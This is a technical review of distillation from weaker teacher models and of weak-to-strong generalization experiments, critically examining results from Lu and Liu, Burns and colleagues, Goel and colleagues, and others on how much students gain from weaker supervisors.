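| 0.7B, 300B | 12.5 | 16.1 | 40.1% | +0.9% | +4.4% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B, 10B | 16.8 | 26.3 | 37.0% | −1.4% | −1.1% | −0.4% |
| 1.7B, 30B | 13.1 | 17.5 | 39.4% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +1.4% |
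| 1.7B, 50B | 12.1 | 15.6 | 39.9% | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B, 300B | 10.2 | 12.8 | 43.2% | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 8B, 10B | 12.8 | 18.5 | 39.4% | +0.3% | +1.6% | +0.9% |
| 8B, 300B | 6.8 | 10.1 | 46.6% | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

The two weakest small teachers, trained on 10 billion tokens, made the student worse on all three measures at every weight tried. Some better teachers helped despite being weaker than the baseline. The clearest case is the 1.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens, which was worse than the baseline on all three measures but improved the student on each of them. A teacher that differed from the baseline only in its random seed also helped, as in Born-Again Networks.

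Some weaker teachers helped more than the strongest ones. The 8B teacher's benefit to downstream accuracy peaked at 4.3% after 30 billion tokens and had fallen to 2.8% by 300 billion. Its out-of-domain benefit peaked at 8.9% after 100 billion tokens and then fell to 7.2%.

Teachers weaker than the baseline helped only when the loss included the true labels. When the student learned only from the weakest teacher, its in-domain perplexity rose by 68.7%, to about 20.5, close to the teacher's 21.2. Learning only from the teacher with the same design and training as the baseline also raised perplexity, by 5.9%. Strong teachers helped even without the labels. The 8B teacher trained on 80 billion tokens, for example, improved the three measures by 3.7% to 7.0%. Weak teachers usually worked best at a weight of 0.2, the lowest one tried, so a lower weight might have done better.

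### How much of the gain is reliable

The table reports each measure at the weight that was best for that measure, so the three gains in one row can come from three different students. In an appendix, Lu and Liu instead pick one weight per teacher, the one with the best average over all 27 tests. The in-domain gain from the 0.7B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens then becomes a loss of 0.3%, because the chosen weight of 0.6 suits the other measures better. Nine of the 24 teachers were worse than the baseline on all three measures. With a separate weight for each measure, four of these nine improved the student on all three. With one weight per teacher, only two did: the 0.7B teacher trained on 100 billion tokens and the 1.7B teacher trained on 30 billion.

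The downstream gains are the least reliable. The baseline scored within 1.5 percentage points of random guessing on five of the 15 benchmarks, and a small change in a low score is a large percentage change. For example, the 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens raised the student's CommonsenseQA score from 18.9% to 20.6%, which counts as a 9% improvement even though guessing would score 20%. The student's plain average over the 15 benchmarks rose only from 40.1% to 40.3%. Without the five benchmarks near guessing, the reported 1.3% gain shrinks to 0.2%. The student also got worse on two benchmarks where it had done fairly well, falling from 62.8% to 60.7% on ARC-Easy and from 51.1% to 49.2% on HellaSwag.

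Chance differences between training runs are also larger than these gains. Lu and Liu trained the 3.8B model on 50 billion tokens twice without a teacher, once to produce a teacher and once as a baseline, and the two runs averaged 42.9% and 42.2% on downstream tasks. Perplexity varies much less, differing by 0.3% in-domain between two runs of the 1.7B model without a teacher, and by even less on average out-of-domain. The out-of-domain gains of 3% or more from weaker teachers are therefore unlikely to be chance.

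### Smaller models that have read more

One small teacher was trained on 300 billion tokens, six times as many as the student. Its average perplexity was slightly worse than the baseline's, but its perplexity on XQuAD, a set of questions and passages in 11 languages, was much lower, at 8.4 compared with 12.1. The distilled student improved by 16.3% on XQuAD, which accounted for a third of its total out-of-domain gain. The "weaker" teacher probably had knowledge that the student lacked here, because it had been trained on more text in other languages.

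To test the effect of size alone, Lu and Liu trained teachers and students of all four sizes on 50 billion tokens each. In all six pairs with a smaller teacher, the student's in-domain perplexity got worse, by 0.3% to 3.2%, while its out-of-domain perplexity improved, by 0.3% to 4.8%. Downstream accuracy improved in five of the six pairs, usually by less than 1%. So smaller teachers improved the student's in-domain predictions only when they had trained on more tokens than the student, but they could improve its out-of-domain predictions even when both had trained on the same number.

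Even with equal budgets, the teacher and student were trained on different text, because Lu and Liu drew their data from the same collection with different random seeds. A teacher could therefore pass on information from documents that were not in its student's training data. In Anil and colleagues' co-distillation, most of the benefit depended on such differences in the data. Training a teacher on exactly the student's 50 billion tokens would show whether the same is true in Lu and Liu's setup.

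A small teacher can also take more compute to train than its student. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the 0.7B teacher, trained on 300 billion tokens, took about 2.5 times as much as the student. Using this teacher lowered the student's in-domain perplexity to about 12.1, while simply training a 1.7B model on 80 billion tokens instead of 50 billion lowered it to 11.5. Training a teacher for this purpose would waste compute, but using an existing one could still be worthwhile.

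### Which tokens improve

To see where the gains came from, Lu and Liu used a looser version of counting flips, sorting about 500,000 tokens by whether the correct token was among each model's ten most probable. For 2.3% of tokens, the smallest teacher had the correct token in its top ten and the baseline did not. For the largest teacher, the figure was 4.9%. Distilled students improved by 30% to 40% on such tokens and got worse by 55% to 65% on tokens where only the baseline had the correct token in its top ten. Lu and Liu conclude that the students absorb new information from their teachers but get worse where the teachers are wrong.

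Luck would produce some of this pattern even without a teacher, as with positive flips, because a second training run would also tend to do better on the first group and worse on the second. A second label-trained student would show how much of the 30% to 40% is due to luck.

Lu and Liu also use the token data to argue that distillation doesn't work by regularization. Students improved by 4% to 12% on the tokens the baseline was least sure about, but by at most about 1% on the easiest ones. Label smoothing, in contrast, should help most where a model is overconfident. However, they calculated the expected effect of label smoothing from a formula and did not train a student with it. Difficult tokens also have more loss to remove. If a teacher reduced every token's loss by 1%, perplexity would fall by 0.5% on tokens with a loss of 0.5 and by about 8% on tokens with a loss of 8.

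Most of the students that improved also became less confident. Confident mistakes raise perplexity a lot and are more common on unfamiliar text, so lower confidence could partly explain why out-of-domain perplexity improved more than in-domain perplexity. Recalibrating the baseline's confidence without a teacher would test this.

### Using the teacher only at the start

In all of Lu and Liu's settings, a higher teacher weight made the loss fall faster at first. With weak teachers, the same high weights led to a worse final loss. This suggests using a weak teacher early in training and then dropping it.

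Using a weak teacher only early in training can replace selecting the images it is used on, because at that stage it is more reliable than the student on almost all of them. An untrained ImageNet student is right on about 0.1% of images, so a teacher with 70% accuracy can correct it on about 70% of them (positive flips) and mislead it on almost none (negative flips). As the student improves, positive flips become rarer and negative flips more common, until the two are equal when the student's accuracy matches the teacher's. Data partitioning has to select the images on which a weak teacher is more reliable because its student is already better overall.

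Timing is a much cruder filter, though. When the student catches up, the teacher may still be right on thousands of images that the student gets wrong, and stopping then means the student can't learn from the teacher on those images. An early teacher mostly helps the student learn faster what it would have learned from the labels anyway.

### Stopping when the student overtakes

Li, Chai and Heide (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, turned this idea into a simple procedure for image models:

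1. They freeze a weaker teacher and measure its score on validation data.
2. The student trains on the usual loss plus a teacher term, whose weight rises briefly, stays constant for a while and then falls. For classification, the temperature also falls from 6 to 1.
3. After each epoch, they compare the student's validation score with the teacher's.
4. Once the student has matched or beaten the teacher twice in a row, they remove the teacher term for good, and training continues normally.

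They measure speed by the number of epochs the student needs to reach a fixed target. The table shows six of their 11 classification results. SGD, AdamW and Muon are optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes.

| Data | Teacher | Student | Optimizer | Target | Speedup | Best accuracy alone | Best accuracy with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 (70.73%) | ResNet-50 | SGD | 65% | 1.62× | 76.52% | 76.81% |
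| ImageNet | ResNet-18 (70.73%) | ResNet-50 | AdamW | 65% | 2.86× | 77.19% | 77.72% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 (70.73%) | ResNet-50 | Muon | 65% | 4.75× | 77.11% | 77.11% |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 (69.62%) | ViT-S/16 | AdamW | 50% | 1.45× | 75.87% | 75.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 (69.70%) | DenseNet-100 | SGD | 60% | 1.83× | 82.08% | 82.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 (85.55%) | ResNet-50 | SGD | 75% | 1.36× | 95.65% | 95.08% |

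The headline speedup of 4.8 times means that the student reached 65% accuracy after 4 epochs instead of 19. This target is below the accuracy of the teacher, and in all 11 classification tests the student was only racing towards a level that an existing model had already passed. The lead was worth much less by the end. Best accuracy rose in seven tests, stayed the same in one and fell in three, and no change was larger than about 0.6 points. (A poster by Li and colleagues describes accuracy as "preserved or improved" in all 11, which overlooks the three declines.)

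A smaller teacher saves training time if the goal is to reach an early level of performance and the teacher already exists. In the poster, training with Muon reached 65% in 1.43 hours instead of 6.38, including the time spent running the teacher. Label smoothing without a teacher didn't produce the same early lead, so uniform regularization probably doesn't explain it.

The teacher also has to be accurate enough. With MobileNetV3-Small, which is about 61% accurate, the same student took 37 epochs to reach 65%, almost twice as long as without a teacher. The stopping rule didn't prevent this, perhaps because the teacher term itself delayed the student in overtaking its teacher. In their paper, Li and colleagues consider a weak teacher suitable if its accuracy is at most 15% lower, in relative terms, than that of the same student trained alone. The poster narrows the range to 5% to 15%. Choosing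 such a teacher for a new task requires guessing how accurate the student will be when trained alone.

### Late-to-Early Training

*A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (2024) had already used early-only distillation in language model pretraining. Its method, SALT, uses a small model as the teacher in the first stage and ordinary training afterwards. On reading comprehension, the small model averaged 46.3% and the large model 53.0% when trained alone. With the small model as an early teacher, the large model averaged 54.6% if the teaching stopped abruptly and 53.7% or 54.0% if it was phased out gradually. The abrupt version scored lower than ordinary training on some commonsense tests, such as PIQA (73.7% against 75.4%).

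Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Late-to-Early Training*, changed what the student copies as well as when. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. In their method, the student's third layer learns to produce representations like those of a small pretrained model's last layer. With $h_s$ and $h_t$ for these two representations, the loss at training step $s$ is

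$$L = L_{\text{next token}} - \lambda_0 \max\!\Big(0,\, 1 - \frac{s}{S}\Big)\cos(h_s, h_t)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction. The weight starts at $\lambda_0 = 0.1$ and falls steadily to zero at step $S = 1500$, about a fifth of the way through training. If the representations differ in length, the method resamples the student's to match. Unlike distillation, this method does not train the student to reproduce the small model's predictions, and the layers above the third can improve on what the small model provides. Aligning the student's middle or last layer worked less well, and perplexity rose after the alignment ended.

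The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks after 20 billion tokens of training. "Full distillation" means that the student is trained to match the small model's outputs throughout training. The 1.4B student was paired with a small model of 135 million parameters, and the 7B student with one of 1.7 billion.

| Student | Labels only | Full distillation | SALT | Late-to-Early, 67% of the steps | Late-to-Early, all steps |
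|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 41.6% | 41.4% | 42.9% | 42.5% | 43.6% |
| 7B | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.7% | 43.9% | 45.5% |

Both methods that dropped the teacher early beat ordinary training, while keeping it to the end hurt performance. A direct test of timing also supports stopping early. With alignment until step 3000, the student was ahead after about 5 billion tokens, but stopping at step 1500 gave the better final result. The comparison with SALT is less certain because Zhao and colleagues didn't tune its settings for their experiments.

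About half of the 1.4B student's two-point gain comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where its score rose from 47.9% to 57.3%. The baseline was below the 50% expected from guessing, so this rise may be weak evidence of greater ability. Without BoolQ, the gain is 1.0 point for the 1.4B student and 1.9 points for the 7B student, which makes the larger model's result more convincing.

The small teachers may not have been less accurate than their students. Zhao and colleagues compare teacher and student by size and don't give the teachers' scores. A fully trained 1.7B model could easily outperform a 7B model trained on only 20 billion tokens. The quality of the teacher's training seems to matter more than its size. When they used GPT-2, from 2019, as the teacher, the 1.4B student scored 40.7% with the small version and 41.1% with the medium one, both below the baseline. They attribute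 this to GPT-2's older and poorer training data. If they are right, the method works by passing on some of what a small model learned from good data that the student hasn't been trained on.

### Better models or faster training

A student with a teacher may score higher after a fixed number of steps only because it learns the same things sooner, so a higher score doesn't prove that the teacher made it better in the long run. With enough training, the ImageNet students reached nearly the same accuracy with or without a teacher, and most of the advantage disappeared.

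The largest improvements in final quality come from short runs. In one of Li and colleagues' object-detection tests, the student's best score rose from 22.6 to 30.7. But they trained on only 5,000 images, and a later version of the smaller teacher network scored 26.2, so the larger student that scored 22.6 alone was probably not close to its limit. Zhao and colleagues trained their 7B model on fewer than three tokens per parameter, compared with about 29 for Lu and Liu's main student. Zhao and colleagues' 1.4B student with alignment even beat a 3B model trained normally on the same amount of text, which is easier to explain if the 3B model was still far from fully trained.

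Lu and Liu provide some evidence from longer training, although they used the teacher throughout. They trained the 1.7B student with a teacher of the same size and training length, at a weight of 0.2, in one run of 50 billion tokens and another of 300 billion. In the longer run, the in-domain gain fell from 1.0% to 0.2%, while the out-of-domain gain hardly changed, from 3.0% to 2.8%. With the 0.7B teacher, the in-domain deficit grew from 0.3% to 0.8%, but the out-of-domain gain rose from 1.6% to 2.4%. Nobody has yet shown whether a teacher used only at the start can leave the same lasting out-of-domain benefit.

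## Weak supervisors in fine-tuning: the supervisor's knowledge or the student's own

Lu and Liu's weak teachers helped only students that also learned from real text. In weak-to-strong generalization, the student learns the task only from its supervisor's labels, so copying can't explain why it often becomes more accurate than the supervisor. The improvement may come entirely from eliciting knowledge the student already had, or the student may also acquire some of the supervisor's knowledge.

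### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, were concerned with future AI systems whose work people can't reliably check. As a stand-in for this problem, they let a small language model play the human supervisor and a larger one play the advanced system. Their models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. For each task, they followed four steps:

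1. They fine-tuned a small model on the true labels of half the training data. This model became the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled the other half.
3. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels, to estimate how well the student could have done. Its accuracy is called the ceiling.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

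$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{student}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{supervisor})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{ceiling}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{supervisor})}$$

With a supervisor at 60%, a student at 70% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 50%. If the student only matches its supervisor, the PGR is zero.

The tasks were classifying text from 22 datasets (all converted to two classes), finding the best move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot answers a person preferred (reward modelling).

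| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | With larger students |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | more than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | rose |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | fell |
| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never above 20% | did not improve |

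Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. Using a chain of increasingly large models, each labelling data for the next, also helped in chess, but it brought only small gains in text classification and none in reward modelling.

A positive PGR doesn't show that the student improved, because the formula leaves out how good the student was before training. Suppose a pretrained model solves 45% of the puzzles without fine-tuning, its supervisor solves 20%, and the ceiling is 60%. If training on the supervisor's labels lowers the student to 35%, the PGR is still 15/40, or 38%. In the chess experiments, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. A weak supervisor can therefore make a pretrained student worse, as happened with Roth and colleagues' image classifiers.

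### Evidence that the student already had the ability

Burns and colleagues attribute the students' success to elicitation of what the students already know. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should already have some idea of whether a piece of code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels only have to indicate which of the student's abilities the task calls for, which they can do even if many of them are wrong.

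Several of their experiments support this explanation:

- On many of seven text tasks, the largest models did about as well with five solved examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on true labels. Models that need so few examples must have learned most of what the task requires in pretraining.
- A simple classifier trained with true labels on the student's internal features averaged 72%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. When the student had first been through fine-tuning on *weak* labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. The weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read off the student's features, although many of the labels were wrong.
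- In reward modelling, extra training on the text of the conversations, without any information about which answers people preferred, raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 points. The supervisor's knowledge of people's preferences was no greater than before, so the improvement must have come from the student's side.
- Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

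These results show that the students had a lot of latent ability that fine-tuning could bring out. The supervisors may also have contributed, since a student could draw on both its own knowledge and its supervisor's.

The tasks may also have made elicitation unusually easy, because questions like those in SciQ, the science dataset, probably appeared in some form in the pretraining text. To avoid this problem, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet to supervise image models pretrained with DINO, a method that uses no class labels. The students still became much more accurate than AlexNet.

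### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

With plain fine-tuning, students usually agreed with their supervisors on more questions than the supervisors got right, so they must have copied some mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it fitted the weak labels more closely. In text classification, stopping training at peak accuracy would have added 15 points to the PGR, but finding that peak requires true labels.

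Burns and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. Let $w$ be the supervisor's probabilities, $q$ the student's, and $\hat q$ the student's current answer written as a distribution, with probability 1 on the class it favours. With $H(a,q)$ again for the cross-entropy with target $a$, the confidence loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H(w,q) + \alpha\,H(\hat q,q)$$

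The weight $\alpha$ increases during the first part of training, so the student at first learns mostly from the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR in text classification from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made smaller students slightly worse.

The loss lets the student keep its own answer when it disagrees with its supervisor, whichever of them is right. As in distillation with true labels, the two terms are equivalent to training on a single target, here $(1-\alpha)w + \alpha\hat q$. The table gives this target for $\alpha = 0.4$ on a question with two possible answers.

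| Case | Supervisor's probability for the true answer | Target for the true answer | Target favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student right, supervisor wrong | 0.3 | 0.58 | the student's answer |
| Student wrong, supervisor right | 0.7 | 0.42 | the student's answer |
| Student wrong, supervisor right and surer | 0.9 | 0.54 | the supervisor's answer |

When the two models disagree, the supervisor's answer prevails only if the supervisor gives it a probability above $1/(2(1-\alpha))$, about 0.83 here. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, the supervisor's answer never prevails. The loss doesn't depend on which model is right, so it must discard some labels that only the supervisor had right. It can still raise accuracy, because a student much stronger than its supervisor will usually be right when they disagree. The selective method of Lang and colleagues carries a similar risk of discarding correct labels.

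Burns and colleagues report that the confidence loss reduced agreement between student and supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong, which suggests that it discarded more bad labels than good ones. But a strong student would also get most of the supervisor's correct answers right, so this comparison would barely change even if the confidence loss discarded everything that only the supervisor knew.

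### Measuring how alike two models' mistakes are

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes that complementary knowledge explains part of the students' gains. If this is right, a student should gain more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own.

They measure this with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Take a set $D$ of multiple-choice questions, and let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that two models give to option $o$. If each model drew its answer at random from these probabilities, the chance of the two answers matching would be the sum of $p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$ over the options. The observed agreement is the average of this chance over all questions:

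$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. CAPA corrects for this with the agreement expected from two models whose errors are unrelated. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If every question has $k$ options, the expected agreement is

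$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

CAPA is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most that would be possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

It is zero for unrelated errors, positive when the models make similar mistakes, and negative when they disagree more than chance would predict.

For example, suppose there are two questions with two options each. The table shows the probabilities that a supervisor and two possible students give to the correct option.

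| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Student A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Student B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For student A, the chance of matching the supervisor is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 on the first question and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 on the second. The observed agreement is their average, 0.32. The expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, so $\kappa$ is (0.32 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.36. Student B's observed agreement is 0.68, and its $\kappa$ is +0.36. Both students get one question right, but only student A is wrong where the supervisor is right, so only student A can learn a correct answer from the supervisor.

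With two options, $c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}$ equals twice the covariance between the probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. CAPA can therefore be low either because the models' knowledge differs or because one of them is so uncertain that its probabilities barely vary from question to question. For example, two identical models that always gave the correct option a probability of 0.6 would have a CAPA of zero.

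### Similarity and gain

Goel and colleagues used four supervisors with about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (gemma-2-2b, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and phi-2) and three students with 7 to 9 billion (gemma-2-9b, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). They trained all 12 pairs on each of 15 text tasks from Burns and colleagues, for a total of 180 training runs. Each task had 10,000 training questions, half for the supervisor and half for the student. All students were trained with the confidence loss.

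Unlike Burns and colleagues, they measured how much each student improved on its own starting accuracy, which they obtained by training only a classifier on top of the pretrained model. Students averaged 75.1% at the start, while supervisors fine-tuned on true labels averaged 79.2%. Although the "weak" supervisors were smaller than their students, they started 4.1 points ahead on average, so positive flips initially outnumbered negative ones.

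Goel and colleagues also tried three other small supervisors but dropped them from the analysis because, on some tasks, they were less accurate than the student at the start and made the student worse. The confidence loss evidently didn't prevent this. The averages are therefore little evidence about supervisors that start out less accurate than their students.

Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes were less like their supervisor's. The correlation between the gain and CAPA, the measure of similarity, was −0.85, so similarity alone accounts for 72% of the variation in gains. After controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for only 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained.

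Even the smaller correlation is hard to interpret. A student that has yet to work out what the task requires will be unsure or close to guessing, so its CAPA with any supervisor will be low. It also has the most to gain from elicitation, so low similarity would predict a large gain even if the supervisor knew nothing the student didn't. Controlling for the gap between supervisor and student removes only part of this effect. A better control would be the gap between the student's starting accuracy and its accuracy after fine-tuning on true labels, which measures how much there is to elicit.

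The 180 runs are also not independent. According to Goel and colleagues, similarity depended mostly on the task and differed little between pairs of models on the same task. The correlation therefore comes largely from differences between 15 tasks, and its reported significance (p < 0.01) is probably overstated if the calculation treats the runs as independent.

### Splitting the test questions four ways

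To separate elicitation from transfer more directly, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of each student on true labels. This "true-label student" represents everything that fine-tuning can bring out of the pretrained model. The copy that learned from the supervisor is the "weakly trained student". The table shows the average accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy | Gain over the initial student in points |
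|---|---|---|
| Initial student | 75.1% | |
| Supervisor | 79.2% | +4.1 |
| Weakly trained student | 82.5% | +7.4 |
| True-label student | 86.3% | +11.2 |
| Supervisor or true-label student right | 89.2% | +14.1 |

The students recovered 3.3 of 7.1 points, or 46%, by Burns and colleagues' formula. The last row shows the oracle accuracy of the two models together. Goel and colleagues regard this as the real ceiling, because a student could in principle combine its own ability with all of the supervisor's knowledge.

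They then grouped the questions by whether the supervisor, the true-label student, both or neither got them right, and measured the weakly trained student's accuracy in each group. The shares in the second column of the next table follow from the accuracies above. For instance, the oracle is 2.9 points more accurate than the true-label student, so the supervisor is right and the true-label student is wrong on 2.9% of questions.

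| Who is right | Estimated share of test questions | Weakly trained student right, test questions | Weakly trained student right, training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 76.3% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| Only the true-label student | 10.0% | 71.9% | 56.4% |
| Only the supervisor | 2.9% | 42.2% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 10.8% | 12.2% | 8.8% |

The shares are rough. Weighting the accuracies in the third column by them gives an overall accuracy of 83.9% instead of 82.5%, probably because group sizes differ between tasks.

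Goel and colleagues argue that where the true-label student is right and the supervisor is wrong, a correct answer from the weakly trained student must come from elicitation, because the supervisor didn't have it. Where the supervisor is right and the true-label student is wrong, they attribute a correct answer to complementary knowledge, because fine-tuning on true labels didn't bring it out of the student. They conclude that elicitation is important and that the supervisor's knowledge also contributes significantly.

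The 71.9% is good evidence for elicitation, because it is how often students gave the right answer on questions the supervisor got wrong. They copied the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28.1%.

### Would another run of the student do as well?

The 42.2% is weaker evidence for transfer, because the true-label student comes from only one training run. The pretrained model may still be able to answer a question that this student gets wrong, and another run might get that question right without help from the supervisor.

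The questions that neither model got right give a first estimate of this effect. The weakly trained student answered 12.2% of them correctly (10.7% to 13.8% across the 12 pairs). Goel and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to chance, because the student could not have learned the answer from either reference model and, with two options, any change from a wrong answer is a correction. If chance were equally common where only the supervisor was right, it would explain 12 of the 42 points, and the other 30 would come from the supervisor. Only the supervisor was right on 2.9% of the questions, and 30% of that comes to 0.9 points of accuracy.

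This base rate is probably too low. Questions that both models miss tend to be hard or wrongly labelled, so another run of the student is likely to miss them too. The supervisor's labels on similar training questions may also have pushed the student towards the wrong answer. Both effects are weaker where the supervisor is right.

Goel and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on the other half of the training data, again with true labels, changes about 10% to 11% of predictions, which allows a fairer estimate. This is a share of all predictions, not only the wrong ones, so we can't compare it directly with the 12.2%. If accuracy stays the same, half of the changes must go from wrong to right, which is 5% to 5.5% of all questions. The true-label student is wrong on 13.7%, so a second run would correct 36% to 40% of the first run's errors, nearly as many as the 42.2% that Goel and colleagues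 attribute to the supervisor. It might correct an even larger share of the errors on questions that a smaller model gets right, since those questions are probably easier.

This estimate is uncertain because the 10% to 11% seems to describe supervisors and students together, and the students' predictions may change less between runs. If only 6% of a student's predictions changed, a second run would correct about 22% of its errors. The supervisor's contribution on these questions could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 30 of the 42 points.

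The higher ceiling has the same problem. Adding the supervisor's correct answers to those of the true-label student raises the oracle's accuracy by 2.9 points, whereas adding a second true-label student's would raise it by an estimated 5 points or more (see above). Zhong and colleagues similarly found that a smaller BERT model could correct no more of a larger one's errors than a second copy of the larger model could.

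Luck weakens the evidence for elicitation less, because if another run of the student gets a question right by chance, the answer still came from the student and not from its supervisor.

### Other clues in the data

Three of the four supervisors came from the same model families as the students. The fourth, phi-2, didn't, so we would expect it to know more that the students lacked. Its students did do best where only the supervisor was right, at 46% compared with 40% to 41% for the others. But they also did worst where only the true-label student was right, at 69% compared with 72% to 74%. They followed their supervisor more often whether it was right or wrong, which could happen if phi-2's labels were more confident or easier to imitate. Their higher score where only phi-2 was right therefore isn't clear evidence that they learned more of what it knew.

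The training questions, for which the student saw the supervisor's labels, are more informative. When the supervisor was right and the true-label student was wrong, the student was right on 59.0% of training questions but only 42.2% of new ones. When the true-label student was right and the supervisor was wrong, the student was right on 56.4% of training questions and 71.9% of new ones. Goel and colleagues describe this as the student falling back on its initial priors on unseen questions. Much of what the student learned from the supervisor was apparently the answers to particular questions, without the knowledge needed to answer others.

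The split also helps show what the confidence loss discards. Questions that only the supervisor gets right make up 2.9 of the 79.2% that it gets right, or about one in 27. If the loss had made students reject all of these answers, their agreement with the supervisor's correct answers would have fallen by less than four points, which would be easy to miss in Burns and colleagues' comparison. On the training questions in this group, Goel and colleagues' students rejected 41% of the correct labels they received. Some rejection is normal in a short training run. Training the same pairs without the confidence term would show how much of it is due to the loss, and whether the 42.2% would rise.

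Two further controls would settle most of the uncertainty about transfer:

- Goel and colleagues could score a second true-label student on the questions that only the supervisor got right. If it also reached about 42%, there would be nothing left for the supervisor's knowledge to explain.
- They could train a student on labels from another copy of itself, with enough mistakes added to match the supervisor's accuracy. Such labels contain no knowledge from a different model. Making the mistakes realistic would be difficult, though, because random errors are easier for a student to ignore than a small model's systematic ones.

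### Later tests

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the basic experiment with two older families of open models, GPT-2 and Pythia. The models had to identify which of two chatbot answers people had preferred in a dataset about harmlessness. Fine-tuning on true labels, weak supervision and testing each used 4,000 examples. A given student generally did better with a larger supervisor. Both explanations predict this, since a better supervisor has more knowledge to pass on and gives fewer misleading labels.

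*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trained students on step-by-step solutions instead of labels. The solutions came from much smaller models that could already reason at length. The students outperformed these teachers and, according to the paper, even did better than when they were trained directly with reinforcement learning (training by reward). The paper calls this knowledge transfer. But the small models may mainly have demonstrated a method, which the students then applied using their own greater knowledge. That would be elicitation, even though the students had not used the method before. The two explanations are harder to tell apart with written reasoning than with labels, because a solution contains both a method and particular facts.

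Theoretical work allows for both sources. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) study simple models in which a student can take easy features of the task from its supervisor and rely on its own pretraining for the hard ones. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) assumes that the student already has the relevant knowledge and studies how training brings it out. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) cite Goel and colleagues' correlation as evidence that a supervisor's accuracy isn't enough to predict its value to a student. This probably holds even if the correlation comes mostly from elicitation, because the student's gain would still depend on the student as well as the supervisor.

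### Strong models make increasingly similar mistakes

If complementary knowledge does contribute, there may be less of it to use in future. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for accuracy. Harder questions showed only slightly more similarity than easier ones, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. The trend was steeper among models with instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow requests), possibly because developers use similar data for it. The study compared models of similar accuracy, but a weak supervisor and its student can differ greatly in accuracy, so the results don't directly show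 that small models are losing the ability to correct large ones.

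## A mathematical model of what a student takes from a weak supervisor

It is hard to tell from experiments with real models which of a student's correct answers came from its supervisor, but in a simple mathematical model we can calculate exactly which parts of the supervisor's labels the student learns. The mathematical model assumes that labels are numbers, such as a person's age or a molecule's solubility, and that training changes only the student's last layer.

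### Training as projection

A pretrained network turns each input $x$ into a list of features $\phi_1(x), \dots, \phi_d(x)$. If training leaves the features fixed and adjusts only the last layer, the student can compute only weighted sums of them, $a_1\phi_1 + \dots + a_d\phi_d$. These sums form a space of functions $S$ that depends only on pretraining. The labels determine which function in $S$ the student learns.

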